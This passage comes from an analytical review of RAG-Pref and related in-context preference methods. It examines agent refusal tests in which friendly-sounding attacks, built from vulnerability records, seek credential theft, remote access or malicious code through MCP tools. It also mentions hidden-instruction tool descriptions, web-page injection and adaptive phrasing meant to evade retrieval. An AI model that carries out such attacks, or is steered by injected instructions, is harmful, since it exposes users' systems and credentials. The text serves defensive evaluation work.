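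This is the closest these experiments come to RAG-Pref's design. The program searches the good and bad stores separately, so the two examples usually come from different questions, and the prompt includes a general instruction about which to follow. Both similarity-based prompts contain two solutions, so they are about the same length. The prompt with a bad solution tied with the one with two good solutions on three datasets and did worse on the other four. It also did worse than a prompt with no examples on every dataset except last letters.

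The benefit of searching through mistakes is less certain. Random correct solutions did at least as well as similar ones on all seven datasets, so the main problem may have been that the nearest examples were too similar to the question or to each other. Searching through an incorrect solution makes the match less close, and it beat random choice by less than a point on average. Liang and colleagues could have tested whether the mistake itself mattered by searching through a correct solution instead.

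### Explaining what went wrong

Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, measured separately how much it helps to tell a model that an answer is bad and to explain why. Their method, TICL, teaches a model to write like a particular person from seven samples of that person's writing. The model attempts the writing task behind one of the samples, compares its draft with the person's text, and explains how the styles differ. If the draft falls short, the program adds it and the explanation to the prompt. The program repeats this for several passes and keeps the prompt that works best on two further samples.

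A GPT-4o judge then decided whether the model's text or the author's own was closer in style to other samples of the author's writing. A win rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. On student emails and essays, GPT-4o won 21.0% of comparisons when given only the author's samples, 23.5% when given its bad drafts as well, and 31.0% when also given the explanations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 43.5%, 46.0% and 54.5%.

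In both cases, the bad drafts added 2.5 points, with standard errors of more than a point on each figure, and the explanations added another 7.5 to 8.5. At least three quarters of the improvement therefore depended on the explanations. Cho and colleagues did not test explanations without the drafts, so a plain description of the author's style might have achieved most of this gain without any bad examples.

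They also swapped the finished prompts between the two models. GPT-4o won only 18.3% of comparisons with the prompt built from Claude's mistakes, fewer than it won with no bad drafts. Swapping only the model that wrote the explanations made no significant difference. The models evidently benefited from seeing their own mistakes, which fits Gao and Das's success with unaided answers. A preference store usually contains other models' bad responses, which may include mistakes that the model reading the prompt would never make.

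*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates new good and bad examples for every request. The language model writes five drafts, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The language model then explains why one was better, turns the explanation into suggestions, and writes five new drafts. After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring of the fifteen drafts. For the question "How do you get water in the desert?", the critique listed oversimplification as a weakness of the worst draft and the description of several methods as a strength of the best. The next draft added more examples and their limitations.

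The researchers compared this with a procedure that repeatedly revised the best draft without using a rejected one. For a 70-billion-parameter model without preference training, both procedures raised the reward score, and the one with a rejected draft scored higher from the second round on. For models that already had preference training, revision alone added little, but the full method still helped. This is good evidence that a bad draft can improve a critique, although the same reward model chose the drafts and measured the gain.

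GPT-4 preferred the method's answer to the best of 60 ordinary drafts in 57.5% of comparisons, so generating more drafts doesn't by itself account for the improvement. Longer answers may account for some of it. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.9% to 48.5%, but after a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the rise was only from 36.9% to 39.1%.

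Agents that learn from past tasks face a similar choice about what to store. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) have an agent write short lessons after each task, about either a strategy that worked or a mistake to avoid. When a new task arrives, the program uses embeddings to retrieve the most relevant lessons and adds them to the agent's instructions. The researchers tested this on shopping tasks on a simulated website and compared it with two other memory designs, one that stores records of whole tasks and one that stores successful procedures.

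| What the memory stores | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Written lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Records of whole tasks (Synapse) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| Procedures (AWM) | 44.4% | 42.2% |

Without any memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the 187 tasks. When failures were added, the agent completed six more tasks with ReasoningBank, two more with Synapse and four fewer with AWM. Differences this small could easily change in another run, but they are consistent with TICL's result that failures were most useful once the model had turned them into advice.

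Ouyang and colleagues used a language model to judge which attempts had succeeded, and it was right 72.7% of the time. When they simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. One possible reason is that a lesson such as "check every page of the order history" is useful whether it came from a success or a failure. Mislabeling a raw example of bad conduct is riskier, because the label is the model's only indication that it shouldn't copy the example.

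### When explanations don't help

In mathematics, models can learn from mistakes without having them explained. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight solved problems in one of three forms: with a correct solution alone, with an incorrect solution followed by the correct one, or with both solutions and GPT-4's explanation of the mistake. The models then had to solve new problems, correct wrong solutions, or say whether a solution was right.

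On average, the models did best when shown both the correct and the wrong solution without an explanation. This also beat adding correct examples on new problems, so the wrong solutions did more than lengthen the prompt. Results for two of the models on school arithmetic show where they improved. The figures for judging solutions are F1 scores, which combine the rates of missed errors and false alarms, and the others are percentages correct.

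| Model and task | Correct only | Both, with explanation | Both, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, solving | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, correcting | 81.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, judging | 83.8 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Command R, solving | 63.1 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Command R, correcting | 17.2 | 25.1 | 31.1 |
| Command R, judging | 50.5 | 57.0 | 64.2 |

After seeing mistakes, Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, became much better at correcting and judging solutions but solved fewer new problems. The prompts showed a wrong solution followed by a right one, so they demonstrated how to correct a solution, which correct solutions alone could not do. Answering a user's question in a preference-retrieval system resembles solving a new problem, where seeing mistakes helped Llama 3 slightly and made Command R worse.

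The disagreement with TICL probably arises because a mistake in arithmetic is easier to find than a difference in writing style. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem often follow the same steps until one of them divides instead of multiplying, whereas a difference in style is spread over the whole text and mixed with differences in content. Alazraki and colleagues also asked models to explain mistakes in new solutions, and human experts rated the explanations about as highly whether or not the prompt had contained example explanations. The models could already work out what was wrong, so GPT-4's explanations may have only made the prompt longer.

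### Pairing, distance and model strength

In every experiment where bad answers clearly helped, the model could compare two answers to the same request. Liang and colleagues' contrastive prompt, which failed, usually mixed answers to different questions. Matched pairs don't guarantee a benefit, however, since Zollo and colleagues used them and the bad answers still lowered the score. RAG-Pref searches for good and bad answers separately, so it doesn't ensure that they respond to the same request.

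The two answers also need to differ clearly in the quality that matters. Zollo and colleagues' losing answers were the least favoured of eight good ones, and Song and colleagues' original pairs may also have been too similar. Gao and Das's artificial styles differed more, and GPT-4 gained from the contrast. A refusal and a completed attack differ even more. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues, without new experiments, that prohibitions are easier to define than preferences because a violation is either present or absent. If so, bad examples should help more with safety than with matters of taste.

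Weaker models have had the most trouble using bad answers. Cho and colleagues found that Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o mini kept writing in the style of drafts the prompt labelled as bad. With test-time preference optimization, the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from round to round, although the method worked for models with 22 and 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at following instructions to use such feedback.

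Halloran's experiments include models with 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters, roughly the range where others had these failures. All the models in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier, and small models have improved considerably since, so the model size at which bad examples become useful has probably fallen.

RAG-Pref's preferred and dispreferred examples are not matched with each other and come without explanations, so the dispreferred ones should add little in general conversation. They may help more against attacks on agents, where even a small model might be able to distinguish refusing from complying.

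### Controls for a fair test

Halloran compares RAG-Pref with good-only retrieval at the same $k$, so RAG-Pref retrieves $2k$ items and good-only retrieval retrieves $k$. If RAG-Pref does better, the reason could be the contrast, the additional text or the wording of the instruction, and the theorems on contrastive information cannot show which.

The following prompts would distinguish between these explanations. The numbers are for $k = 2$, and every prompt should be run on the same model with the same requests.

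| Prompt | Preferred items | Dispreferred items | If it matches RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-only retrieval | 2 nearest | None | The bad examples add nothing |
| Equal number of items | 4 nearest | None | More good examples would do as well |
| Swapped labels | The 2 bad items | The 2 good items | The model ignores the labels |
| Random bad examples | 2 nearest | 2 at random | Searching the dispreferred side is unnecessary |
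| Instruction alone | None | None | A written rule would do as well |

Equalising the number of items means adding a third and fourth preferred response, which are less similar to the request than the first two. A developer can check for this by also comparing one preferred and one dispreferred response with two preferred ones, as Gao and Das did. The prompts should also have similar numbers of tokens, because a refusal may be one sentence long and the record of an attack much longer. The program should skip duplicate refusals.

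Swapping the labels is the most direct test of whether the model uses them. If it does, its answers should become clearly worse, because the bad responses are now labelled as the ones to copy. But swapping them by exchanging the two groups of text also changes which group comes just before the request. The test therefore needs four prompts, covering both orders of the groups with both the correct and the swapped labels. Zollo and colleagues came close to this test with mislabelled answers, but their prompts for it included no winning answers.

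In the random condition, the program picks dispreferred responses from the same store without considering the request. If these work as well as the nearest ones, the developer could use a fixed list of bad examples, which is simpler and can be cheaper. Testing a prompt with neutral text of the same length would show whether the examples need to be bad.

RAG-Pref's instruction makes little sense without its examples, so the last condition needs a rule that works alone, such as "Refuse requests that would expose passwords, however politely the user asks." Whoever writes the rule should see the stored examples but not the test requests. The rule could compete strongly with RAG-Pref, since in Gao and Das's StackExchange test, a description GPT-4 wrote of the difference between good and bad responses worked almost as well as the examples. The developer should also try the rule with good-only retrieval,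 because the two might match RAG-Pref without showing the model any bad responses.

Safety tests should include harmless requests as well as attacks under every experimental condition. Examples of attacks might make a model more likely to refuse requests of any kind, and in a test with only attacks, the higher refusal rate would look like better detection of attacks.

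## Tests of refusal by tool-using agents

RAG-Pref has its largest measured effects in tests of whether AI agents refuse harmful requests. The agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model specifies a tool, such as one that reads files, and its inputs. An MCP server then carries out the action and returns the result.

The harmful requests are falsely benign attacks (FBAs). Their casual, friendly tone keeps them from sounding dangerous, and many models have learned to refuse requests that do. Halloran cites earlier tests in which Llama-3.3-70B refused requests containing words such as "hack" and "steal" but complied when the testers removed those words.

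### The requests and the judges

Halloran collected attacks from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list of security flaws with 291,161 entries in April 2025. Of these, 34,391 concerned Linux, running malicious code, gaining remote access or stealing credentials. Halloran used GPT-4o to convert each entry into a series of commands and judge whether an agent could do the same with ten basic file-handling tools. For the 1,150 entries that passed, GPT-4o generated the tool calls and a friendly request. Halloran kept 115 attacks for testing and used the other 1,035 for DPO training and the preference store.

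Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the benign requests, proposing useful tasks for each tool while playing roles such as a college student or a business executive. It wrote 1,035 for training and, in 2025, another 171 for testing. Halloran checked all the benign requests by hand but only a sample of the attacks. The stated total of 4,410 preference pairs is more than twice the 2,070 training requests, so either some requests produced several pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

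Each model answered every test request ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A small classifier trained to recognise refusals checked the answers first. If it found no refusal in an answer to an attack, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was also one of the models under test, checked the answer again. An answer to an attack counted as a refusal if either judge labelled it as one. For benign requests in 2025, the second judge instead rechecked answers that the classifier had labelled as refusals. In both cases, the second check could only improve a model's score.

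This may have raised all the scores without affecting the comparison between methods. But models with RAG-Pref sometimes warned about security and then offered to help anyway, and a judge could mistake this for a refusal. Halloran checked the judges against stock refusal phrases, 20 generated refusals and answers to benign requests, which are all easier to classify than a warning followed by help.

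The judges also assessed only what the model wrote. An agent that agrees to an attack may be unable to carry it out, especially if it runs on a one-billion-parameter model.

### Mean refusal rates

The mean refusal rate is the share of all answers to attacks that are refusals. Halloran measured it in 2026 for five open models, each tested without refusal training, after DPO, and after SafeDPO. The last two columns show the rates for the same models with OPAD or RAG-Pref added.

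| Model | Refusal training | Nothing added | OPAD | RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | None | 32% | – | 63% |
| | DPO | 45% | – | 74% |
| | SafeDPO | 47% | – | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 35% | 43% | 95% |
| | DPO | 43% | 47% | 97% |
| | SafeDPO | 45% | 37% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | None | 15% | 59% | 28% |
| | DPO | 31% | 61% | 58% |
| | SafeDPO | 40% | 66% | 88% |
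| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| | DPO | 15% | 47% | 59% |
| | SafeDPO | 13% | 45% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 16% | 41% | 64% |
| | DPO | 18% | 44% | 68% |
| | SafeDPO | 19% | 46% | 64% |

Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate was 22% with neither training nor retrieval, 30% after DPO, 33% after SafeDPO, 62% with RAG-Pref alone and 77% with SafeDPO and RAG-Pref combined. RAG-Pref had its largest effect on Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised the refusal rate from 35% to 95%, while DPO raised it to 43%.

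Llama-3.2-1B was the exception. It refused only 28% of the time with RAG-Pref alone, slightly less than after DPO and less than half as often as with OPAD. OPAD was also slightly ahead of RAG-Pref on the DPO-trained copy, with 61% refusals to 58%. A model this small may struggle with a prompt that asks it to treat two groups of examples in opposite ways, as some of the weaker models in earlier experiments did. OPAD changes the token probabilities directly, so it depends less on the model's ability to follow such a prompt.

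OPAD was also at a disadvantage because Halloran ran it with its developers' general principle about harmlessness, which had no information about these attacks, while RAG-Pref could draw on over a thousand attacks of the same kind. OPAD might have done better with a principle that mentioned credentials and remote access.

Halloran reports that combining training with RAG-Pref produced an average 3.7-fold improvement over the original models. The same gain produces a larger ratio when a model starts with a lower score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved 4.2-fold with RAG-Pref but failed to refuse 41% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B improved only 2.7-fold but failed to refuse 5% of the time.

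### Ten attempts at the same attack

The strict refusal rate is the share of attacks that a model refuses in all ten attempts. Suppose a model refuses attack $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time. For $n$ attacks, the expected rates are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{strict} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{10} .$$

A model that refuses every attack with probability 0.9 has a mean rate of 90% and a strict rate of only 35%. If it always refuses 90% of the attacks and never refuses the other 10%, both rates are 90%. Comparing the two rates shows whether a model's failures are scattered over many attacks or concentrated on a few.

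The strict rates below come from Halloran's 2025 experiments. The means come from either year, and they match where both years have one. The last column shows the strict rate that would result if the model were equally likely to refuse every attack.

| Model | Mean | Strict | Strict if all attacks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 23.8% | Under 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 43% | 34% | Under 0.1% |
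| Llama-3.1-8B, RAG-Pref | 95% | 73.4% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO and RAG-Pref | 97% | 79.8% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, RAG-Pref | 64.3% | 19.3% | 1.2% |

Without any treatment, Llama-3.1-8B refused about a quarter of the attacks every time and rarely refused the rest. RAG-Pref raised the model's strict refusal rate by about 50 points, so the result for this model doesn't depend on the measure used.

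The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looks much less safe on the strict measure than on the mean refusal rate. With RAG-Pref, it refused nearly two thirds of the time, but for four out of five attacks, at least one of ten attempts got past it. If a company required a score of 60% before releasing an agent, as in Halloran's example, this model would pass on the mean rate but fall far short on the strict one.

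Halloran also calculated a majority rate, the share of attacks that a model refuses more than half the time. For Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref, the majority rate was 99.1%, which suggests that one attack in 111 succeeds. But by the strict rate, more than one attack in five got at least one answer that wasn't a refusal. Halloran concluded that mean and majority rates "drastically oversell security" and recommended the strict rate for agents, because one successful attack can give an intruder access to the whole computer. The 2026 results nevertheless include only mean rates.

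The better measure depends on the attacker. If an attacker can resend a request until it works, their success rate should be closer to what the strict measure implies, and higher still with a hundred attempts. If they send one request to each of a thousand agents, it should be closer to what the mean implies.

DPO also compares better with RAG-Pref on the strict measure. In the 2025 results, DPO had a higher strict rate than RAG-Pref on four of the eight models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B, and a copy of each that Halloran had trained further on mathematical reasoning. The 2026 averages leave out all of these four except Llama-3.2-1B.

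The 2025 averages for strict refusal are unreliable. Halloran gives an average of 8.5% for the eight original models and 6.7% after DPO, but also reports that DPO improved strict refusal by 87% on average. The 6.7% figure can't be right, because after DPO the strict refusal rate was 34% for Llama-3.1-8B and 23.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. Even if the other six models had never refused, the average would be 7.2%. The figures for individual models are safer to use.

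### How precise the rates are

With only 115 test attacks, the rates could easily have been several points higher or lower with a different sample. For a rate of 45%, the standard error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{115}} \approx 0.046,$$

which gives a 95% range of about 9 points either way. This is the right figure if the model treats each attack the same way every time, because ten identical answers provide no more information than one. If instead it were equally likely to refuse every attack, the 1,150 answers would count separately and the range would shrink to 3 points. The strict rates suggest that most models lie somewhere in between.

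The gap between 43% and 95% is far too large to be due to sampling error, but sampling error could easily explain the gap between DPO's 43% and SafeDPO's 45% on the same model, or OPAD's 3-point lead on DPO-trained Llama-3.2-1B. The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, but many entries in the catalogue describe similar flaws, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The strict rates of 73.4%, 79.8% and 19.3% don't fit a test set of 115 attacks, because no whole number out of 115 gives any of them. They do fit 80, 87 and 21 out of 109, so six attacks may have dropped out of the analysis. This would hardly change the sampling error, but anyone repeating the experiment should find out why the rates don't fit the full test set.

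### Benign requests

In 2025, Halloran gave the models the 171 benign test requests to check that they weren't refusing everything. All the models accepted nearly every request in all ten attempts, with or without DPO or RAG-Pref.

This is reassuring, but the test had two weaknesses. Halloran accepted only combinations of judges that classified every answer to the benign test requests as an acceptance. If those answers all came from models without RAG-Pref, the result is still informative about what RAG-Pref does. If some came from models with RAG-Pref, the near-perfect score is partly due to how the judges were chosen.

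The benign requests were also probably too easy, because Claude wrote them as examples of each tool's ordinary uses. A harder test would include legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as an administrator asking to see a log file to fix a fault. Retrieval is most likely to cause mistaken refusals of these requests, because the closest stored examples may be attacks.

The 2026 results include no test with benign requests to agents. Halloran relied instead on general conversation benchmarks to show that the models remained helpful. Those benchmarks don't measure whether an agent has begun to refuse reasonable requests to read or edit files. The 2025 test didn't cover SafeDPO or OPAD.

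### Retrieval as a reminder

RAG-Pref made the DPO-trained models refuse far more often, even though its preference store held the same data they had been trained on. Halloran calls RAG-Pref a "test-time reminder" of what a model learned in training.

If reminding a model of its training were the main effect, retrieval should help a trained model more than an untrained one. The table shows how many percentage points RAG-Pref added to the mean refusal rate.

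| Model | No refusal training | After DPO | After SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 31 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 13 | 27 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 50 | 45 |

Only Llama-3.2-1B fits the prediction. For the others, retrieval added about as much without training as with it. Llama-3.1-8B was already close to 100%, which left little room for a larger gain after training, but the other three had plenty of room.

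A simpler explanation for those four models is that the examples worked the same way whether or not the model had trained on them, and that the effects of training and retrieval were roughly additive. Llama-3.2-1B may have needed training before it could use the examples well.

A developer could test the reminder explanation by training a model on half the attacks and then comparing two preference stores, one built from that half and one from the other. If retrieval works as a reminder, the store built from the half used in training should produce more refusals.

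### Whether DPO had a fair chance

Halloran's DPO training used QLoRA, so it adjusted only a small set of added weights called low-rank adapters. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is probably too low for adapters.

According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, adapters typically need about ten times the learning rate used to train all the weights, and people often forget to raise it when they switch to adapters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the experiments behind this advice. Halloran adapted the training recipe from Zephyr, an open chat model, which allows a more direct comparison. The model card for *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, a version trained with DPO and the same kind of adapters, lists a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, exactly ten times Halloran's.

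Halloran trained on the data for fifteen passes, which partly makes up for the small steps. DPO doubled the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B, so training had some effect. Halloran also reports that the loss for the 14-billion-parameter model soon stopped falling and that 90 passes did not significantly improve strict refusal.

However, a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to refuse. The loss depends only on how much training changes the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training makes the stored attack response 150 times less likely without changing the probability of the refusal. The loss still falls from 0.69 to about 0.007, close to its minimum of zero.

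This is a real possibility because the dispreferred responses were tool commands, whereas in Halloran's published examples the models replied to attacks with friendly offers of help. Making the commands less likely would not necessarily make those offers less likely. A developer who wanted a strong baseline could use the model's own compliant answers as the dispreferred responses, or first fine-tune the model on refusals.

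Halloran compared ten loss functions on Llama-3.2-1B, and the standard one did best, at 31.4%. The comparison is inconclusive because a learning rate that is too low could hold back all ten. *Learning Rate Matters* describes a similar problem in research on adapters, where many studies have reported improvements over the basic method without searching widely for good training settings. The paper re-examined nine variants of the method with extensive searches over learning rate, batch size and other settings.

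Halloran's results therefore show that RAG-Pref beat DPO trained with one recipe. They don't support a general claim about the limits of training against these attacks. Repeating the DPO runs at several learning rates, and choosing the best rate on a separate set of attacks, would show how much of RAG-Pref's 52-point lead on Llama-3.1-8B remains.

### The good-only baseline

Good-only retrieval did badly in the agent tests. In 2025, Halloran found that RAG-Pref's strict refusal rate was on average 11.3 times that of good-only retrieval. The ratio was 40 for Llama-3.1-8B, so good-only retrieval must have reduced that model's strict rate from 23.8% to about 1.8%. In the 2026 comparison, RAG-Pref's mean refusal rate was on average 2.8 times that of good-only retrieval, which again made Llama-3.1-8B and one of the DeepSeek models less likely to refuse.

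The reason is probably that the good-only store of 2025 held only benign requests, so a disguised attack retrieved examples of ordinary, acceptable ones. Instructing the model to follow those examples closely in effect means instructing it to treat the attack as normal.

The comparison shows that adding attacks to a collection of benign requests is very useful, but it doesn't show that dispreferred examples add anything to a good-only store that contains well-written refusals, which a sensible developer would include. For Gemma-2-2B, RAG-Pref's strict rate was only 1.1 times that of good-only retrieval, so the benign examples or the changed prompt must account for most of any improvement from retrieval.

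It is unclear whether the 2026 store had the same contents as the 2025 one, but the refusal rates suggest that it did. The 14-billion-parameter model with RAG-Pref had a mean refusal rate of 64.3% in 2025 and 64% in 2026, and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and RAG-Pref had a mean of 97% both times. If the 2026 store had held refusals on the preferred side, the prompts would have been considerably different, and such similar rates would be surprising.

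Halloran used one system prompt for all tests without retrieval and a different template for the tests with it. Dropping the ordinary prompt, which came from a guide to connecting open models to MCP tools, might have helped RAG-Pref. But the change of template alone can't explain the gain for at least two of the models, because good-only retrieval used almost the same template and made those two refuse less.

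### How similar the test attacks are to the stored ones

GPT-4o wrote both the test attacks and the stored attacks, using the same instructions, the same ten tools and the same types of attack. The store therefore probably contains something very similar to most test attacks, and refusal rates could be much lower for attacks from another source. The similarity doesn't make the comparison with DPO unfair, because the trained models had the same advantage.

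GPT-4o wrote the attacks and Claude wrote the benign requests, so the two groups may differ in tone and phrasing as well as intent, and an embedding search could pick up those differences. If a test attack retrieves stored attacks partly because GPT-4o tends to ask for favours in a certain way, the high refusal rate is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to real attackers.

A developer could investigate this without running a language model. For each test request, a program would find the nearest stored request and report whether that stored request was an attack or benign. If this rule identified 95% of the attacks, the search would account for most of the method's ability to detect attacks, and the developer could put it in front of the agent as a filter. In a second test, the developer would remove one type of attack, such as credential theft, from the store and then test the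 model on that type alone.

None of the attacks were adaptive, that is, written with knowledge of the defence. Halloran plans to test adaptive attacks in future work. An attacker who knew roughly what the store contained could phrase a request so that it is close to the benign examples.

The tests also left out the kind of attack that had prompted the research, in which an agent finds harmful instructions on a web page. The attack they used was the user's own message, so RAG-Pref could search for examples similar to it. When the instructions are hidden in a web page, the user's message is harmless and would retrieve harmless examples. The harmful text arrives only after the agent has used a tool, so RAG-Pref would need to repeat its search on everything a tool returns. Halloran did not test this.

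### Larger models and other benchmarks

All five models in the 2026 results date from 2024 or early 2025, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. Stronger models might recognise more of these attacks without retrieval, in which case it would help them less. But they might also make better use of the retrieved examples.

No independent replication appears to have been published. Halloran's public code and data should make one fairly easy, since they include the procedure for measuring refusals. The Hugging Face page for *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* links to one dataset but no models or demonstrations based on the work. Halloran did not release the trained models because of the risk of misuse, so anyone checking the DPO results has to repeat the training.

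Newer benchmarks test a much wider range of attacks on agents. *MCPSECBENCH* (2025) covers 17 types and tests complete products, including Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used real MCP servers to test 13 models on 245 tasks, such as finding financial information or managing a code repository. Each task contained one of 20 types of attack, and a program checked what the agent had done. The attack success rate ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These models were much larger than Halloran's, so size alone did not prevent the attacks.

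The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because an agent can fail to carry out an attack without refusing it. Halloran's data also cover only three of the 20 attack types in *MCP-SafetyBench*, and those three begin with the user's input. Three quarters of the benchmark's attacks involve a malicious or altered server, for example one whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions. Others change messages as they pass between the user, the model and the tools, and these succeeded 82% of the time on average. A high refusal rate on Halloran's three types is therefore weak evidence that an agent would refuse the rest.

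Zong and colleagues tested adding a short safety instruction to each request, but did not test retrieval. Across all 20 attack types, the instruction barely reduced the attack success rate, from 39.9% to 38.7%. Results were clearly worse for two types, including one in which a malicious tool has a name similar to a trusted one.

On the three types that Halloran studied, however, the instruction reduced successful attacks by 21.5 percentage points for malicious code, 21.4 for credential theft and 10.8 for remote access. These figures rest on few tasks, since the benchmark has only about 32 attacks that come from the user, spread over five types. Even so, a fixed written rule may achieve part of what RAG-Pref does against these attacks, without a store or search. Halloran did not compare RAG-Pref with such a rule on its own in the prompt.

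## Benchmarks of general conversation scored by a language model

Halloran also tested RAG-Pref on ordinary conversation, using two benchmarks in which a language model scores the answers. Models scored higher with RAG-Pref than without retrieval in 14 of 15 comparisons and the same in the other. On average, using only the good examples produced most of the gain.

### How the two benchmarks work

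AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early public chatbot. The model under test answers each one, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, acts as the judge, comparing that answer with its own. The judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average over all requests is the raw win rate. A model as good as GPT-4 Turbo would score 50%.

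LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, which makes the raw win rate easy to manipulate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

They therefore introduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. They fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts that predicts the probability $q$ of model $m$ beating the baseline $b$ on request $x$:

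$$q = \sigma\Big((\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the typical spread of the length differences. $\phi$ is how much length affects the verdict, and the tanh limits the effect of very large differences. The last term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average of $q$ over all requests with the middle term set to zero.

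If the quality and difficulty terms for one request add up to −1 and a longer answer contributes 0.5, the predicted chance of winning is 38% with the length term and 27% without it.

After this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when Dubois and colleagues asked for shorter or longer answers. The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

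LMSYS, the research group that created Chatbot Arena, introduced MT-Bench in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The benchmark includes follow-up questions, and GPT-4 was its original judge. In the version Halloran used, the judge scores each answer without comparing it with another model's.

### The models and the preference store

Halloran used the five versions of Llama-3-8B from the contrastive-information estimates, which came from the researchers behind *DPO Meets PPO* (2024). All five had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and four then had preference training based on UltraFeedback. One of the four used DPO, and the others used these methods:

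- PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.
- SimPO is a relative of DPO that does without a reference model.
- RTO, or reinforced token optimization, uses a DPO-trained model to reward individual tokens and then trains with PPO.

The preference store also held UltraFeedback pairs. *DPO Meets PPO* includes one of these pairs, in which a user asks whether a hyrax or a dog has two hands. The preferred response explains in four sentences that neither has hands. The dispreferred response also concludes that neither has two hands, but it thanks the user, objects to the question and proposes a better one. A model that retrieved this pair would see both responses without the question, and could learn to answer directly.

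### Splitting the gain into two steps

The table gives length-controlled win rates. The last two columns show the gain from adding good examples and the further gain from switching to RAG-Pref's prompt, which contains both good and bad examples.

| Model | No retrieval | Good-only retrieval | RAG-Pref | Gain from good-only retrieval | Further gain from RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.17% | 13.26% | 14.48% | −0.91 | +1.22 |
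| DPO | 14.46% | 21.81% | 24.82% | +7.35 | +3.01 |
| PPO | 18.30% | 27.78% | 28.59% | +9.48 | +0.81 |
| SimPO | 16.85% | 19.66% | 23.18% | +2.81 | +3.52 |
| RTO | 36.17% | 36.56% | 37.45% | +0.39 | +0.89 |
| Average | 19.99% | 23.81% | 25.70% | +3.82 | +1.89 |

On average, good examples alone supplied about two thirds of the total gain of 5.7 points, but almost 90% of their contribution came from the DPO and PPO models. For the other three models, switching from good-only retrieval to RAG-Pref raised the score more than the good examples had. Good examples alone slightly lowered the SFT model's score, and RAG-Pref brought it back to just above the original.

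The results on the other two measures were similar. Each cell below gives the score with no retrieval, then with good-only retrieval, then with RAG-Pref.

| Model | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.44 → 10.37 → 10.87 | 5.74 → 5.97 → 6.01 |
| DPO | 12.86 → 16.83 → 19.50 | 6.00 → 6.12 → 6.19 |
| PPO | 14.66 → 17.76 → 19.07 | 6.22 → 6.45 → 6.49 |
| SimPO | 10.56 → 14.66 → 18.14 | 5.84 → 5.74 → 5.84 |
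| RTO | 31.30 → 32.67 → 34.29 | 6.54 → 6.75 → 6.83 |
| Average | 15.76 → 18.46 → 20.37 | 6.07 → 6.21 → 6.27 |

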